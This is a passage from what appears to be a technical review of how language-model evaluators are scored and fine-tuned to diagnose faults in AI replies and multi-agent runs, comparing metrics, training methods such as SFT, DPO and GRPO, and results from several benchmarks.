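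This did not happen when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen. On WAD, recall on two-fault replies fell from 26.8% to 24.9% after SFT and 25.0% after DPO. The 1.8-point fall after DPO is about 140 of the 7,956 faults in that test. On the other two collections, recall fell by about half a point or less. The trained evaluators found no more faults than the untrained one, so the strictness of exact-set scoring can't explain the lack of improvement.

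Precision might still have changed if training altered the number of codes per answer. Suppose the untrained evaluator named two codes for every one-fault reply in WAD and included the correct one in 24.9% of replies. Its precision would be about 12.4%, since at most one of the two codes could be correct. If it named only one code after training and was right just as often, its precision would double, but its reported accuracy would stay at 24.9%.

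### How blaming everyone can earn a good score

Lenient measures have the opposite problem, because an evaluator can score well on them without diagnosing anything. The clearest example comes from the benchmark introduced in *Aegis*. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected faults into the work of teams of AI agents, and an evaluator has to name the faulty agents and the types of fault.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used 600 of these conversations to compare GPT-4.1 with a rule that marks every agent as at fault. The rule uses only the list of agent names, not the messages.

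| Measure (%) | GPT-4.1 | Blame every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Recall | 45.1 | 70.2 |
| Micro-F1 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| Macro-F1 | 15.3 | 18.1 |
| Exact set | 20.7 | 1.5 |

On micro-F1 the two are practically tied, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.3 to 2.8 points. On macro-F1, averaged here over agent names, the rule scores higher. They differ clearly only on exact-set accuracy, by 19.2 points. Xu and Gao also tried blaming only the agent that spoke last. That rule did much worse than blaming everyone on micro-F1 (21.4%) but better on exact-set accuracy (6.3%), so the two measures rank these rules in opposite orders, even though neither rule considers what the agents did.

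A rule that blames every agent should have 100% recall. Its recall was 70.2% because 417 of the names in the labels match no agent on the list, mostly because of capitalization or stray spaces. When Xu and Gao corrected those, GPT-4.1 led slightly on micro-F1, 67.3% to 62.9%, and its lead on exact sets barely changed, at 19.5 points. The tie was therefore partly due to formatting errors, but even with the names corrected, micro-F1 makes a rule that ignores its input look almost as good as GPT-4.1.

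Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, explain why this happens. They proved that a classifier with no information about individual cases maximises its expected F1 by answering yes every time. If a share $b$ of the possible answers is correct, naming all of them gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $b$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is small, this score is low and matters little. In the audited conversations, nearly half the listed agents were faulty, and at $b = 0.5$ the formula gives a score of 67%. The share of faulty agents depends on the benchmark's design. Kong and colleagues targeted an average of 3.6 of 4 agents in one type of team and 1.0 of 5 in another.

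The random baseline in their paper does little to reveal this, because its micro-F1 for naming faulty agents is only 4.5%, and almost any evaluator looks good beside that. The public data has changed across revisions, and the paper does not identify the one it used. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the audit's, but the gap between 4.5% and 49.2% is still too large to ignore.

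The problem also affects lists of fault types. Runs in the *Aegis* dataset contain an average of 2.6 injected faults, drawn from 14 types. If the faults in a run are all of different types, naming all 14 every time would give a micro-F1 of about 31%. The best untrained model Kong and colleagues tested scored 23.5% on fault types. In *VIABLE*, naming all twelve codes for every two-fault reply would give 28.6%, more than the 25.3% Qwen would get if it always used both guesses. The benchmark's limit of two codes prevents this, which makes its recall figures much more informative.

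An evaluator's best answer depends on the measure, even when its probability estimates stay the same. To maximise exact-set accuracy, it should give the single most probable set of faults. To maximise F1, according to Lipton and colleagues, it should name every fault whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. If that best F1 is 50%, the threshold is 25%, so it should name a fault it considers only 30% likely. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) shows that an evaluator optimised for exact sets can lose a lot on F1. If a study trains an evaluator for one measure and tests it on the other, a low score may therefore have little to do with how well the evaluator finds faults.

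### What a training study should report

A study of whether training improves diagnosis should report per-fault recall and precision before and after training, on the same replies, along with the average number of codes per answer. Readers can then tell whether the evaluator finds more faults or just names more codes. The study should also report exact-set accuracy, which measures how often a developer could accept the whole diagnosis unchanged. At-least-one accuracy adds little on its own, because an evaluator with no limit on its guesses can reach 100% by naming every code. Micro-F1 is a reasonable summary only if the study also gives the score an evaluator would get by naming every code.

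Evaluations should also report recall and precision for each code. If an evaluator learned to recognise truncated replies but lost the ability to recognise unsafe advice, its average could stay the same, but a blind pedestrian would be much worse off. Macro-F1 combines the per-code scores into one number, so it doesn't show which codes changed.

The test should also include replies with no faults. *VIABLE* has none in its diagnosis task, so its scores don't measure how often an evaluator reports faults in a good reply. This matters in ordinary use, where most replies may be fine. If 10 replies in 100 are faulty and an evaluator reports faults in a fifth of the good ones, it raises 18 false alarms, which is more than the number of faulty replies.

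## How a language model writes a list of faults, and what training does to the list

Zhao and colleagues asked each evaluator for a bare list of codes, such as `["P4","A1"]` for the reply that leaves out the seating area and wrongly calls the path safe. A language model writes such a list one code at a time, and after each code it either ends the list or adds another. SFT and DPO change the probabilities of these steps, and even correct labels can change them in an unhelpful way.

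### One code at a time

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Leaving aside the brackets and quotation marks that never vary, the probability of the list is a product of four terms:

$$\pi(\text{P4, A1} \mid x) = \pi(\text{P4} \mid x)\;\pi(\text{continue} \mid x, \text{P4})\;\pi(\text{A1} \mid x, \text{P4})\;\pi(\text{stop} \mid x, \text{P4, A1}).$$

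Here $x$ is the input, "continue" is a comma and "stop" is a closing bracket. If the four terms are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.95, the list has a probability of 11.4%. The reversed list, A1 and then P4, may have a quite different probability.

An older approach is to train a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each code. For text, this is usually BERT, a much smaller language model that doesn't generate text. The classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each code, converts it to a probability $\sigma(z_k)$ with the logistic function, and outputs every code whose probability exceeds a threshold. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so P4 and A1 can both get 0.95 if both faults are obvious.

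Only one code can come first in a written list, so the probabilities of P4 and A1 in that position can't add up to more than 1. If P4 gets 0.95, A1 can get at most 0.05, however obvious the false assurance is, so a low probability for A1 there doesn't show that the model has missed the fault.

### Near-certainty at every step

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities in Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions and with versions they had trained using SFT. The four tasks were labeling emotions in tweets (SemEval), labeling emotions in online comments (GoEmotions), labeling moral values in Reddit posts (MFRC), and tracking which objects were in which boxes. An input can have several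 labels in all four tasks, though none of them is fault diagnosis.

On the tweets, the 8B base model most often gave its top label a probability of about 40%. The 70B instruction-tuned and SFT models usually gave theirs close to 100%, for both the first label and the second. A label often had almost no probability one step before the model wrote it.

The runner-up at one step, meaning the second most probable label, was a poor predictor of the next label. Depending on the model, the runner-up for the first label failed to come next in 48% to 69% of cases on the tweets and 22% to 50% on GoEmotions. When it didn't come next, it usually never appeared, even if the model wrote more labels (at least 78% of such cases on the tweets and 91% on GoEmotions). The probabilities also gave little indication of when a model would stop. On average, the second label was less accurate than the first.

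The team also tested whether a model's later labels are already determined when it writes the first. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the model's list from its internal state at that moment. For the 8B instruction-tuned model on GoEmotions, the probes reached a micro-F1 of 0.90 for the whole list but only 0.22 for the labels after the first. On the tweets, the drop was much smaller, from 0.78 to 0.68, so the model's internal state sometimes contains a good deal of information about the later labels.

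If the training lists always follow one order, each position has only one right code, and a perfect evaluator would give that code a probability of 100%. Near-certainty is therefore a problem only when the model is nearly certain of a wrong code or loses a fault it had partly detected.

Ma and colleagues conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning both sharpen the pattern. They tested SFT directly, but their evidence on reinforcement learning comes from comparing base models with instruction-tuned or chat versions. Developers usually train those versions in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

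SFT nevertheless made the lists more accurate. The table gives the F1 score for each input, averaged over all inputs.

| Method | GoEmotions | MFRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, written list | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, written list | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 after SFT, written list | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERT, one output per label | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The paper prints identical SFT scores in its 8B and 70B tables, so it's unclear which model they belong to, but they are higher than either model's scores without SFT. BERT scored higher still, by 0.06 on GoEmotions and 0.13 on MFRC, though each test set had only 200 inputs, which makes the smaller lead less certain. Since SFT did raise scores, writing labels one at a time doesn't prevent a model from learning from labelled examples, and it can't by itself explain why training barely helped in *VIABLE*.

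### What fine-tuning teaches about length and order

Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the length or order of their evaluators' lists, so what follows about their experiment is inference.

SFT trains an evaluator on when to end the list as well as which codes to put in it. After the first code, the target is a closing bracket if the reply has one fault and a comma if it has two. If the evaluator can't tell whether a second fault is present, it minimises its loss by giving the comma a probability equal to the share of training replies with two faults. The mix in the 10,000 training examples is unknown, but if it matches the whole benchmark, where 55% of samples have two faults, that probability is 0.55.

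A small change in this mix could have a large effect on the answers. An evaluator that always writes the most probable token would continue every time if the probability of continuing were 55%, and stop every time if it were 45%. If it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, then at 55% it would stop after one code in 45% of two-fault replies.

The published scores show that the SFT model doesn't always stop after one code. If it did, its exact-set accuracy would be zero, but it kept 85% of the untrained model's exact-set accuracy on WAD, 78% on VisAssist and 96% on VIA-EgoDex. It could still have become somewhat more likely to stop early.

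The order of the codes could matter too. The prompt requires the most severe fault first, but the paper's example lists P4, an unmentioned seating area, before A1, a false assurance of safety. That is the taxonomy's order, though many people would consider the false assurance more serious. If the training targets followed the taxonomy's order, they sometimes contradicted the prompt.

Taxonomy order would also cause trouble for an evaluator that notices faults in a different order. Suppose it is sure about the false assurance (A1) and only suspects the omission (P4). If it lists A1 first, it would probably then stop or name something other than P4, because P4 always comes before A1 in the training lists and SFT would have taught it that P4 is very unlikely after A1.

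SFT also gives the model no practice at recovering from its own errors, because the model learns to predict each code after seeing the correct earlier ones. When it writes its own list, it may start with a false alarm such as C2 and then have to choose the next code after that mistake.

All this could reduce accuracy on two-fault replies, but it explains much less about one-fault replies, where the evaluator needs to write only one correct code and training still barely improved accuracy. Unless the trained evaluator stopped making a second guess, which could hide an improvement in its first, it probably had trouble recognising the fault, and changing how it writes lists wouldn't help.

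### Preference pairs that share a correct code

DPO compares two complete lists, and the rejected list is often partly right. When it is, what the model learns depends on where the two lists first differ. Here are four possible rejected lists for the chosen list P4, A1.

| Rejected list | First difference | Main effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| P4, C2 | Second code | After P4, favours A1 over C2 |
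| P4 | Stop or continue | After P4, favours continuing |
| A1 | First code | Favours starting with P4 instead of A1 |
| A1, P4 | First code | Changes the order, though both lists are right |

Whatever comes before the first difference cancels out. Write $\Delta$ for the change in a code's log-probability since the start of DPO. Leaving out the tokens for continuing and stopping, the quantity that DPO increases for the first pair is

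$$\beta\big[\Delta(\text{P4}) + \Delta(\text{A1} \mid \text{P4})\big] - \beta\big[\Delta(\text{P4}) + \Delta(\text{C2} \mid \text{P4})\big] = \beta\big[\Delta(\text{A1} \mid \text{P4}) - \Delta(\text{C2} \mid \text{P4})\big].$$

The two P4 terms disappear, so this pair only teaches the evaluator what to write once P4 is in the list, and can't teach it to notice the omission.

Rejecting a list that contains only A1 teaches the evaluator to look for P4, but it also lowers the probability of starting with A1, which is a real fault. An evaluator that reliably spots false assurances but rarely spots omissions could lose some of the skill it has. Rejecting a list that contains only P4 discourages stopping early with less risk to that skill.

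Standard DPO penalises a correctly copied drug name in a rejected answer just as it penalises a made-up one. *GAW-PO* (2026) proposes weighting the tokens of the rejected answer to reduce this side effect. In three worked examples, the weights were larger near the point where the answer went wrong and small for the correct parts.

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to writing fault lists. Models extract structured records from text, and the chosen and rejected outputs may differ in only a few tokens. The paper describes two problems with ordinary DPO in this setting. Much of the training signal goes to formatting unrelated to the error, and the gap between the outputs can widen while a correct but uncertain label becomes less probable.

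Their remedy changes both the preference pairs and the training loss. To build the pairs, they run the SFT model on validation data and count which labels it confuses. They then create rejected outputs by swapping in a commonly confused label, deleting a record, adding a false one or changing a link between records. These make up 60% of the pairs, and the rest come from experts' examples of ambiguous cases. The loss gains an SFT-style term that protects correct tokens to which the model gives a low probability. On SciERC, a test of extracting information from scientific text, the method improved the scores for labels and links by 11.59% relative to SFT. It also beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison. The gain over SFT reflects the combined effect of the new pairs and the new loss.

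For fault diagnosis, the deletions and additions would need to balance. If every rejected list were too short, the evaluator could do well by writing longer lists, even without finding more faults.

Correct answers also lose probability when the outputs are very different from structured records. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this loss likelihood displacement and shows that it can be severe even when the training data is a single prompt with one-token answers. When the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers also fell sharply on test data.

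*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains how this can happen. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability, so the rejected answer can dominate training. If both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. In fault diagnosis, the gain could go to another wrong list, such as P1, A1. Zhao and colleagues don't report these probabilities, so we can't tell whether this affected their DPO model.

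### Counting faults when there are many

An evaluator limited to two codes does not have to judge how many faults a badly flawed output contains. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in evaluators without such a limit. These evaluators compare a machine-written radiology report with a reference report and count the clinically significant errors.

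The team used RadEval, a set of 148 chest X-ray studies with three candidate reports each. Experts had counted the errors of each type in these reports. Most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors when the experts had found fewer than six, and too few when they had found more than six. Evaluators would produce this pattern if they had a rough idea of a report's quality and guessed a typical number of errors. The experts' own mistakes could also explain some of it, because they will have overlooked errors in some of the reports with the lowest expert counts.

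An experiment with injected errors avoids that problem. The researchers had GPT-4.1 introduce one, two or three errors of the same type, either false findings or omissions, into reference reports from another dataset, RaTE-Eval. Every evaluator caught most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator, the rank correlation between the true and reported counts was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for omissions, depending on the prompt.

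These evaluators had the correct report to compare against, which should make omissions much easier to find. An evaluator of replies to blind users has only the video. A list of codes would probably also hide repeated omissions, because a reply that leaves out both a seating area and a flight of stairs gets the code P4 only once.

Bologna and colleagues also fine-tuned an evaluator, Qwen3-30B, to write an overall score instead of a count. Its rank correlation with radiologists' scores on RaTE-Eval was 0.578, compared with 0.490 for GPT-4.1 mini, which wasn't fine-tuned but had ten scored examples in its prompt. On RadEval, which Qwen3-30B hadn't trained on, its correlation with the experts' error counts was only 0.185. The experiment shows that training can make scores more accurate on data like the training data, but it doesn't test whether training improves counting.

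### Why some training labels are never learned

A model may still get some of its own training examples wrong after training appears to have finished. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models after SFT by turning each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option, and asking the model each question several times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model was right in less than a fifth of its attempts. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

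The researchers identified five causes and tried a remedy for each:

- **Missing knowledge.** The base model doesn't know something that it needs to make sense of the example. Further pre-training on relevant documents, followed by SFT, raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4% to 14.1%. Simply running SFT for longer helped very little.
- **Conflict with earlier knowledge.** The model is confident of a different answer. Pre-training on verified information raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points.
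- **Contradictory labels.** Similar inputs have incompatible answers. Removing wrong examples and keeping the other conflicting ones in separate batches added 2.5 to 2.9 points.
- **Forgetting.** Later examples overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Shuffling the data and repeating neglected parts added 1.2 to 1.5 points.
- **Too little training on rare or complex patterns.** Extending training for as long as validation results kept improving added 1.8 to 1.9 points.

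Several of these could apply to fault codes. Failing to extract details from the video resembles missing knowledge, which extra SFT did little to supply. The model may also apply its own criteria for an "unjustified inference". The training labels could be inconsistent too, with "the path is safe" listed under A1 in one example and under C2 in another.

Some combinations of faults may also be too rare in training. Zhao and colleagues combined faults from different groups, which allows 53 pairs of codes. If 55% of the 10,000 training examples had two faults, spread evenly over these pairs, each pair had about 104 examples, and every example had a different mix of scene, question and wording. Whether that is enough depends on how much the evaluator can reuse what it learns about each code separately when two codes occur together.

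The average of 15.3% is too low to explain the result in *VIABLE* on its own, because a model that had learned the other 85% in a general way should have improved much more on new replies. But the average comes from other tasks, and answering multiple-choice questions may be easier than writing an unprompted diagnosis, so the share of unlearned labels could be higher for fault codes.

### Asking about each code separately

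A developer can stop the codes from competing by asking the evaluator a separate question about each of the twelve codes, such as whether the reply omits critical information or gives unsafe advice. The order of the codes then has no effect, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide when to end the list. The developer can also set a different threshold for each code.

Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested a kind of language model that fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. When asked to answer yes or no for every topic on a list at once, the model answered yes to the first topic for every news story. Changing the order of the topics moved the error to whichever topic was now first. Asking about each topic separately raised macro-F1 from 10.9% to 38.2%, while micro-F1 stayed almost the same,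 at 41.6% and 40.6%.

The wording of the question also mattered. Asking an instruction-tuned model about a document's main topic, instead of whether the document expressed a topic, raised micro-F1 from 60.6% to an average of 78.1% over three runs.

Separate questions don't always help. When Ma and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B whether each label was reasonable, its F1 score rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on GoEmotions but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on MFRC. The 8B model did slightly worse on both. Kumar also found that a T5 model he fine-tuned to write lists of labels beat the best classifier with separate outputs on GoEmotions (micro-F1 of 57.1% against 43.3%) and news topics (93.0% against 89.4%). He doesn't report T5's scores on the other four datasets because its lists there were unreliable. The two studies don't show that either written lists or separate outputs are better overall.

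False alarms are a practical difficulty when an evaluator answers a separate question about each of the twelve fault codes. Suppose each question about an absent fault has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others. A reply with two faults has ten absent codes, so the chance of avoiding any false alarm is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Even an evaluator that found every real fault would have an exact-set accuracy of only about 60% on such replies. It would also have to answer twelve questions instead of writing one short list.

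### Spreading the target over all correct codes

Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, propose a way to keep the speed of a single answer. They give every category its own special token and have the model produce one probability distribution over these tokens. For an input with several correct labels, they train the model to match a target that spreads the probability over all of them. In the simplest version, a reply with the faults P4 and A1 would have a target $q$ of 0.5 for each, and the loss would be

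$$L = -\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k = -0.5\log p_{\text{P4}} - 0.5\log p_{\text{A1}},$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for code $k$. Neither code comes first, so the order in which someone wrote the labels has no effect. The evaluator then selects every code with enough probability.

The paper doesn't specify exactly how the target is constructed or how labels are selected, and it gives results only for tasks with one correct label. On one of these tasks, recognising people's intentions from text and video, training raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-27B from 43.3% to 62.7%. This shows that the single-token format can work with video, but not that it can find several labels at once.

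Dai and colleagues also randomly change which token stands for which category during training, so the model has to read the descriptions in the prompt instead of memorising the tokens. With ten new random assignments, accuracy on the same task averaged 61.6%, almost as high as before. An evaluator trained this way on fault codes might adapt more easily to a revised taxonomy.

Spreading the probability has a weakness, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. An evaluator should give P4 and A1 0.5 each if a reply clearly has both faults, and also if it clearly has only one of them but either is equally likely. The distribution therefore doesn't show whether to list one code or two. Separate yes-or-no outputs can distinguish the two cases, with both probabilities near 1 in the first and near 0.5 in the second.

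### Accepting the codes in any order

It is also possible to keep the written list and change the loss so that the order doesn't matter. Exact-set accuracy already accepts A1, P4 as a correct answer when the label is P4, A1, but ordinary SFT treats it as a mistake. An order-insensitive loss adds up the probabilities of both versions:

$$L = -\log\big[\pi(\text{P4, A1} \mid x) + \pi(\text{A1, P4} \mid x)\big].$$

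Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.1 to the list P4, A1 and 0.3 to A1, P4. Ordinary SFT on P4, A1 has a loss of 2.30 and makes the evaluator less likely to write A1, P4, the order it was more likely to use. The order-insensitive loss is 0.92, and three-quarters of its training signal strengthens that more likely order. An evaluator that detects the false assurance first could then write A1 first and still learn to add P4. Two codes have only two orders to compute, but five codes would have 120.

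*Set-LLM* (2025) deals with order in the prompt instead. It changes the model so that rearranging the options in a question can't affect the answer, and it outperformed the alternatives in accuracy or speed on four multiple-choice datasets. The same change could stop the order of the twelve fault definitions from influencing the evaluator, but the evaluator would still write its codes one after another.

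Shuffling the codes in each training list approximates the order-insensitive loss with less compute. A1 would come before P4 about as often as after it, so starting with either code would no longer rule out the other. However, the first code would become partly unpredictable, so even a perfect evaluator would have an average loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every two-fault list. Part of the training signal would also go into fitting an order that has no meaning.

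## Studies in which training on labelled faults raised accuracy

The lack of improvement in *VIABLE* is unusual. In three other studies, SFT on labelled faults raised a language model's micro-F1 on fault codes by 5 to 31 points. Of the three, only *Aegis* used outputs that were all faulty, often in several ways, as Zhao and colleagues did. It also had the smallest gains on the codes, though its evaluators improved much more at naming who had made the mistakes.

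### How *Aegis* injects faults into a team's work

Kong and colleagues built the *Aegis* dataset from six systems in which several language model agents work together on a task, for example by debating an answer. They began with runs that had correctly solved tasks in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and tool use. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, the least random setting, so that any later failure would come from the faults they injected.

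For each successful run, the researchers drew up plans that assigned fault codes to agents. A plan might make the critic skip its checks and the solver ignore part of the task. A separate model, the manipulator, carried out the plan by rewriting an agent's input to provoke the fault or by replacing the agent's output with a faulty one. The researchers kept the altered run only if the team failed the task, which happened in 76.5% of attempts on the debating system but only 34.1% on DyLAN, a system whose agents interact in a changing network. The plan became the run's label, a set of pairs that each match an agent with a fault code.

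This produced 9,533 failed runs containing 24,843 faults. The 14 fault codes come from MAST, the list by Cemri and colleagues, and each has between 1,513 and 2,310 examples, so none is rare. Three experts classified the main fault in 100 runs without seeing the labels. Their agreement with one another was 0.85 by Fleiss' kappa, and their average agreement with the injected labels was 0.81. Because they chose only one code per run, this check gives little evidence of whether the full sets of codes were right.

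Kong and colleagues used 600 runs for testing, about 7,100 for training and 1,800 for validation. One successful run could yield several faulty versions, and the researchers don't report whether versions of the same run were in both the training and test data.

### Three training methods for the same runs

For SFT, the input contains the definitions of the 14 codes and the full log of the run. The target answer is a list of agents and codes, without any explanation.

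For GRPO, the researchers designed a reward that gives partial credit. Each agent $n$ and code $y$ that the evaluator names together earn a score:

$$\text{score}(n, y) = \begin{cases} c_{\text{pair}} & \text{if agent } n \text{ committed fault } y, \\ c_{\text{agent}} & \text{if } n \text{ is at fault but } y \text{ is the wrong code for it}, \\ c_{\text{code}} & \text{if only the code appears in the labels}, \\ -p & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

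An agent or a code can earn partial credit only once, and naming it again counts as a false alarm. The reward adds up these scores and divides by the highest possible total:

$$R = \frac{c_{\text{bonus}} + \sum \text{score}(n, y) - \text{penalties}}{|P|\,c_{\text{pair}} + c_{\text{bonus}}}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of labelled pairs. A correctly formatted answer gets the small bonus, and an answer in an invalid format gets a negative reward. The penalties apply to repetition and to answers with more than twice as many pairs as the label.

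Suppose the critic skipped its checks and the solver ignored part of the task. With illustrative values, each correct pair of agent and error code adds 1, a pair with only the agent or only the code correct adds 0.3, a false alarm subtracts 0.2, and correct formatting adds 0.1. The total is divided by the maximum of 2.1. An evaluator that diagnoses the critic correctly but gives the wrong code for the solver's fault scores (0.1 + 1 + 0.3)/2.1, or 0.67. If it instead names the planner, which made no error, and also gives the wrong code, it scores (0.1 + 1 − 0.2)/2.1, or 0.43. A reward for exact sets would give both answers 0, whereas partial credit lets GRPO learn from groups in which no answer is fully right.

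Partial credit also rewards some guesses. With these values, naming an agent and giving it an arbitrary code raises the expected score if the agent has more than a 40% chance of being at fault. In systems where most agents are at fault, blaming all of them would therefore usually raise the score.

The third method, contrastive learning, uses a text encoder with about 23 million parameters instead of a large language model. The encoder turns each message in the run into a vector, and an attention mechanism picks the three messages that seem most relevant. Training moves their vectors towards stored vectors for the right agent and code, and away from those for the wrong ones. It also moves each vector towards that of the matching message in the original successful run. This is an odd choice, because the difference between the two messages reveals the fault. Another loss term penalises the model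 for giving an agent-code pair a higher probability than the agent or the code alone.

### Naming who erred and naming what went wrong

The table shows micro-F1 on the 600 test runs, in percent. The middle column ignores the codes, and the last column ignores the agents.

| Evaluator | Agent and code | Agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 5.0 | 27.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 5.1 | 60.0 | 19.6 |
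| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 7.1 | 35.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.0 | 21.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 9.7 | 64.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 6.9 | 45.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 5.5 | 35.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | 16.6 | 76.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GRPO | 6.8 | 49.7 | 21.2 |
| Contrastive model | 8.3 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Best untrained score by a larger model | 7.9 | 42.0 | 23.5 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 14B model beat every model without this training, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all three measures. Its score rose by 41 points on agents but by only 7 on codes. The 7B model more than doubled its score on agents, but its score on pairs barely changed, so it learned to identify which agents were at fault but not what they had done wrong.

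Agents are also easier to guess, since a team has only three to five. An evaluator that named all 14 codes every time would score roughly 31% on codes, and even the trained 14B model scored below that.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because a list of all 14 codes is useless to a developer. SFT raised the 14B model's precision on codes from 23.2% to 32.7% and its recall from 15.1% to 22.1%. Macro-F1 on codes rose much more, from 5.9% to 27.7%, which suggests that the untrained model had rarely identified most of the codes. The trained model still missed about 87% of the agent-code pairs.

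The published figures are not fully consistent. The trained 14B model's precision of 92.8% and recall of 55.4% on agents give a micro-F1 of 69.4%, not the published 76.5%. By the same calculation, its gain on agents falls from 41 points to 35, and the 7B model's tiny gain on pairs becomes a small loss. Neither correction changes the overall pattern.

SFT made the 14B model slightly worse on SmolAgents and Magentic-One, two of the six systems, which together supplied less than a tenth of the runs. Kong and colleagues suspect that the model had specialised too much in the common systems. The GRPO version's performance on these two stayed about the same.

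### A test on failures that people labelled

Kong and colleagues used Who&When, an earlier benchmark with 184 failures that people had explained in writing, to test whether the training carried over to natural faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash converted each explanation into exactly one of the 14 codes, so this test doesn't measure how well an evaluator names several faults.

The gains on agents and pairs were much smaller than on the *Aegis* test. SFT raised the 14B model's micro-F1 from 49.9% to 51.1% on agents and from 0 to 4.0% on pairs. Its score on codes rose from 1.6% to 9.9%. That gain was slightly larger than on *Aegis*, but the trained model barely beat a random baseline, which scored 8.7%. The 7B model stayed below that baseline on codes, at 6.8%, and SFT lowered its score on pairs from 2.3% to 1.3%. Without fine-tuning, o3 scored 14.9% on codes.

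GRPO raised all three scores of a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing before it answers. Its score on pairs rose from 2.0% to 8.1%, the largest gain of any trained model. Its score rose from 4.7% to 11.3% on codes and from 37.9% to 53.1% on agents, although its scores on the *Aegis* test hardly changed.

Longer SFT widened the gap between the two tests. Scores on *Aegis* kept rising, but scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the training data and then fell. Kong and colleagues concluded that the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic runs instead of features that carry over to other data, so they stopped at two passes. Because they used Who&When to choose the stopping point, the reported scores on it may be slightly too high.

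### One code per answer, with a reference to compare against

For *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 21,702 answers from two Chinese chatbots, ERNIE Bot and Hunyuan, and injected no faults into them. Three annotators labelled each answer independently, and a senior annotator reviewed the result. The annotators found 8,026 answers faulty and labelled each with one of 15 codes, such as "hallucination" or "missing answers". They agreed on the codes with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83.

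The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 18,806 of these answers to produce an evaluator, MisAttributionLLM. Given the question, the answer and a correct reference answer, it writes a short explanation, then a code (or "NULL" for a good answer), and finally a score. On the other 2,896 answers, its micro-F1 on codes was 82.9%, compared with 52.7% for the base model and 73.1% for GPT-4.

Much of this improvement came from the model wrongly flagging far fewer good answers. The base model caught 84.1% of the faulty answers, but only 48.2% of the answers it flagged were faulty. After training, it caught 95.6% of the faulty answers, and 98.5% of the answers it flagged were faulty.

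Xu and colleagues report that accuracy in choosing the code rose from 44.1% to 83.6%, but the size of this improvement is less clear because they don't specify whether the figures include good answers. About two-thirds of the test answers appear to be good, so if the figures include them, an evaluator that called every answer good would reach about 67%. In that case, the detection scores imply that the share of faulty answers given the right code rose from about 20% to 51%, which would still be a large gain.

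MisAttributionLLM cannot assign more than one fault to an answer. When an answer had several, the annotators chose the most relevant, and Xu and colleagues list co-occurring faults as a problem for future work. The dataset is also very unbalanced, with reasoning faults accounting for 60% of the faulty answers and safety faults appearing only eight times in the dataset.

### Several codes for generated questions

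In *ErrEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators that can assign several fault codes to a single quiz question. Another model writes each question from a passage and a target answer. The ten codes cover faults such as spelling errors, facts that contradict the passage and questions that don't fit the target answer. An eleventh label means "no error".

Fu and colleagues began training with 1,800 questions to which GPT-4o had added chosen faults. They kept a question only if at least two of three language models labelled the fault as present with high confidence. They then ran their trained evaluator on the output of ordinary question-writing models, added its most reliable labels to the training data, and had people check some of the doubtful ones. They repeated this several times, and the training set never exceeded 3,870 questions.

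The evaluators were tested on 140 questions that people had labelled. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the share of the codes an evaluator named that were wrong. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, used here with a separate output for each code.

| Evaluator | Micro-F1 | Exact set | Wrong codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, untrained | 26.1 | 8.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 53.8 | 38.6 | 47.6 |
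| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 56.8 | 53.6 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 69.9 | 66.4 | 25.7 |
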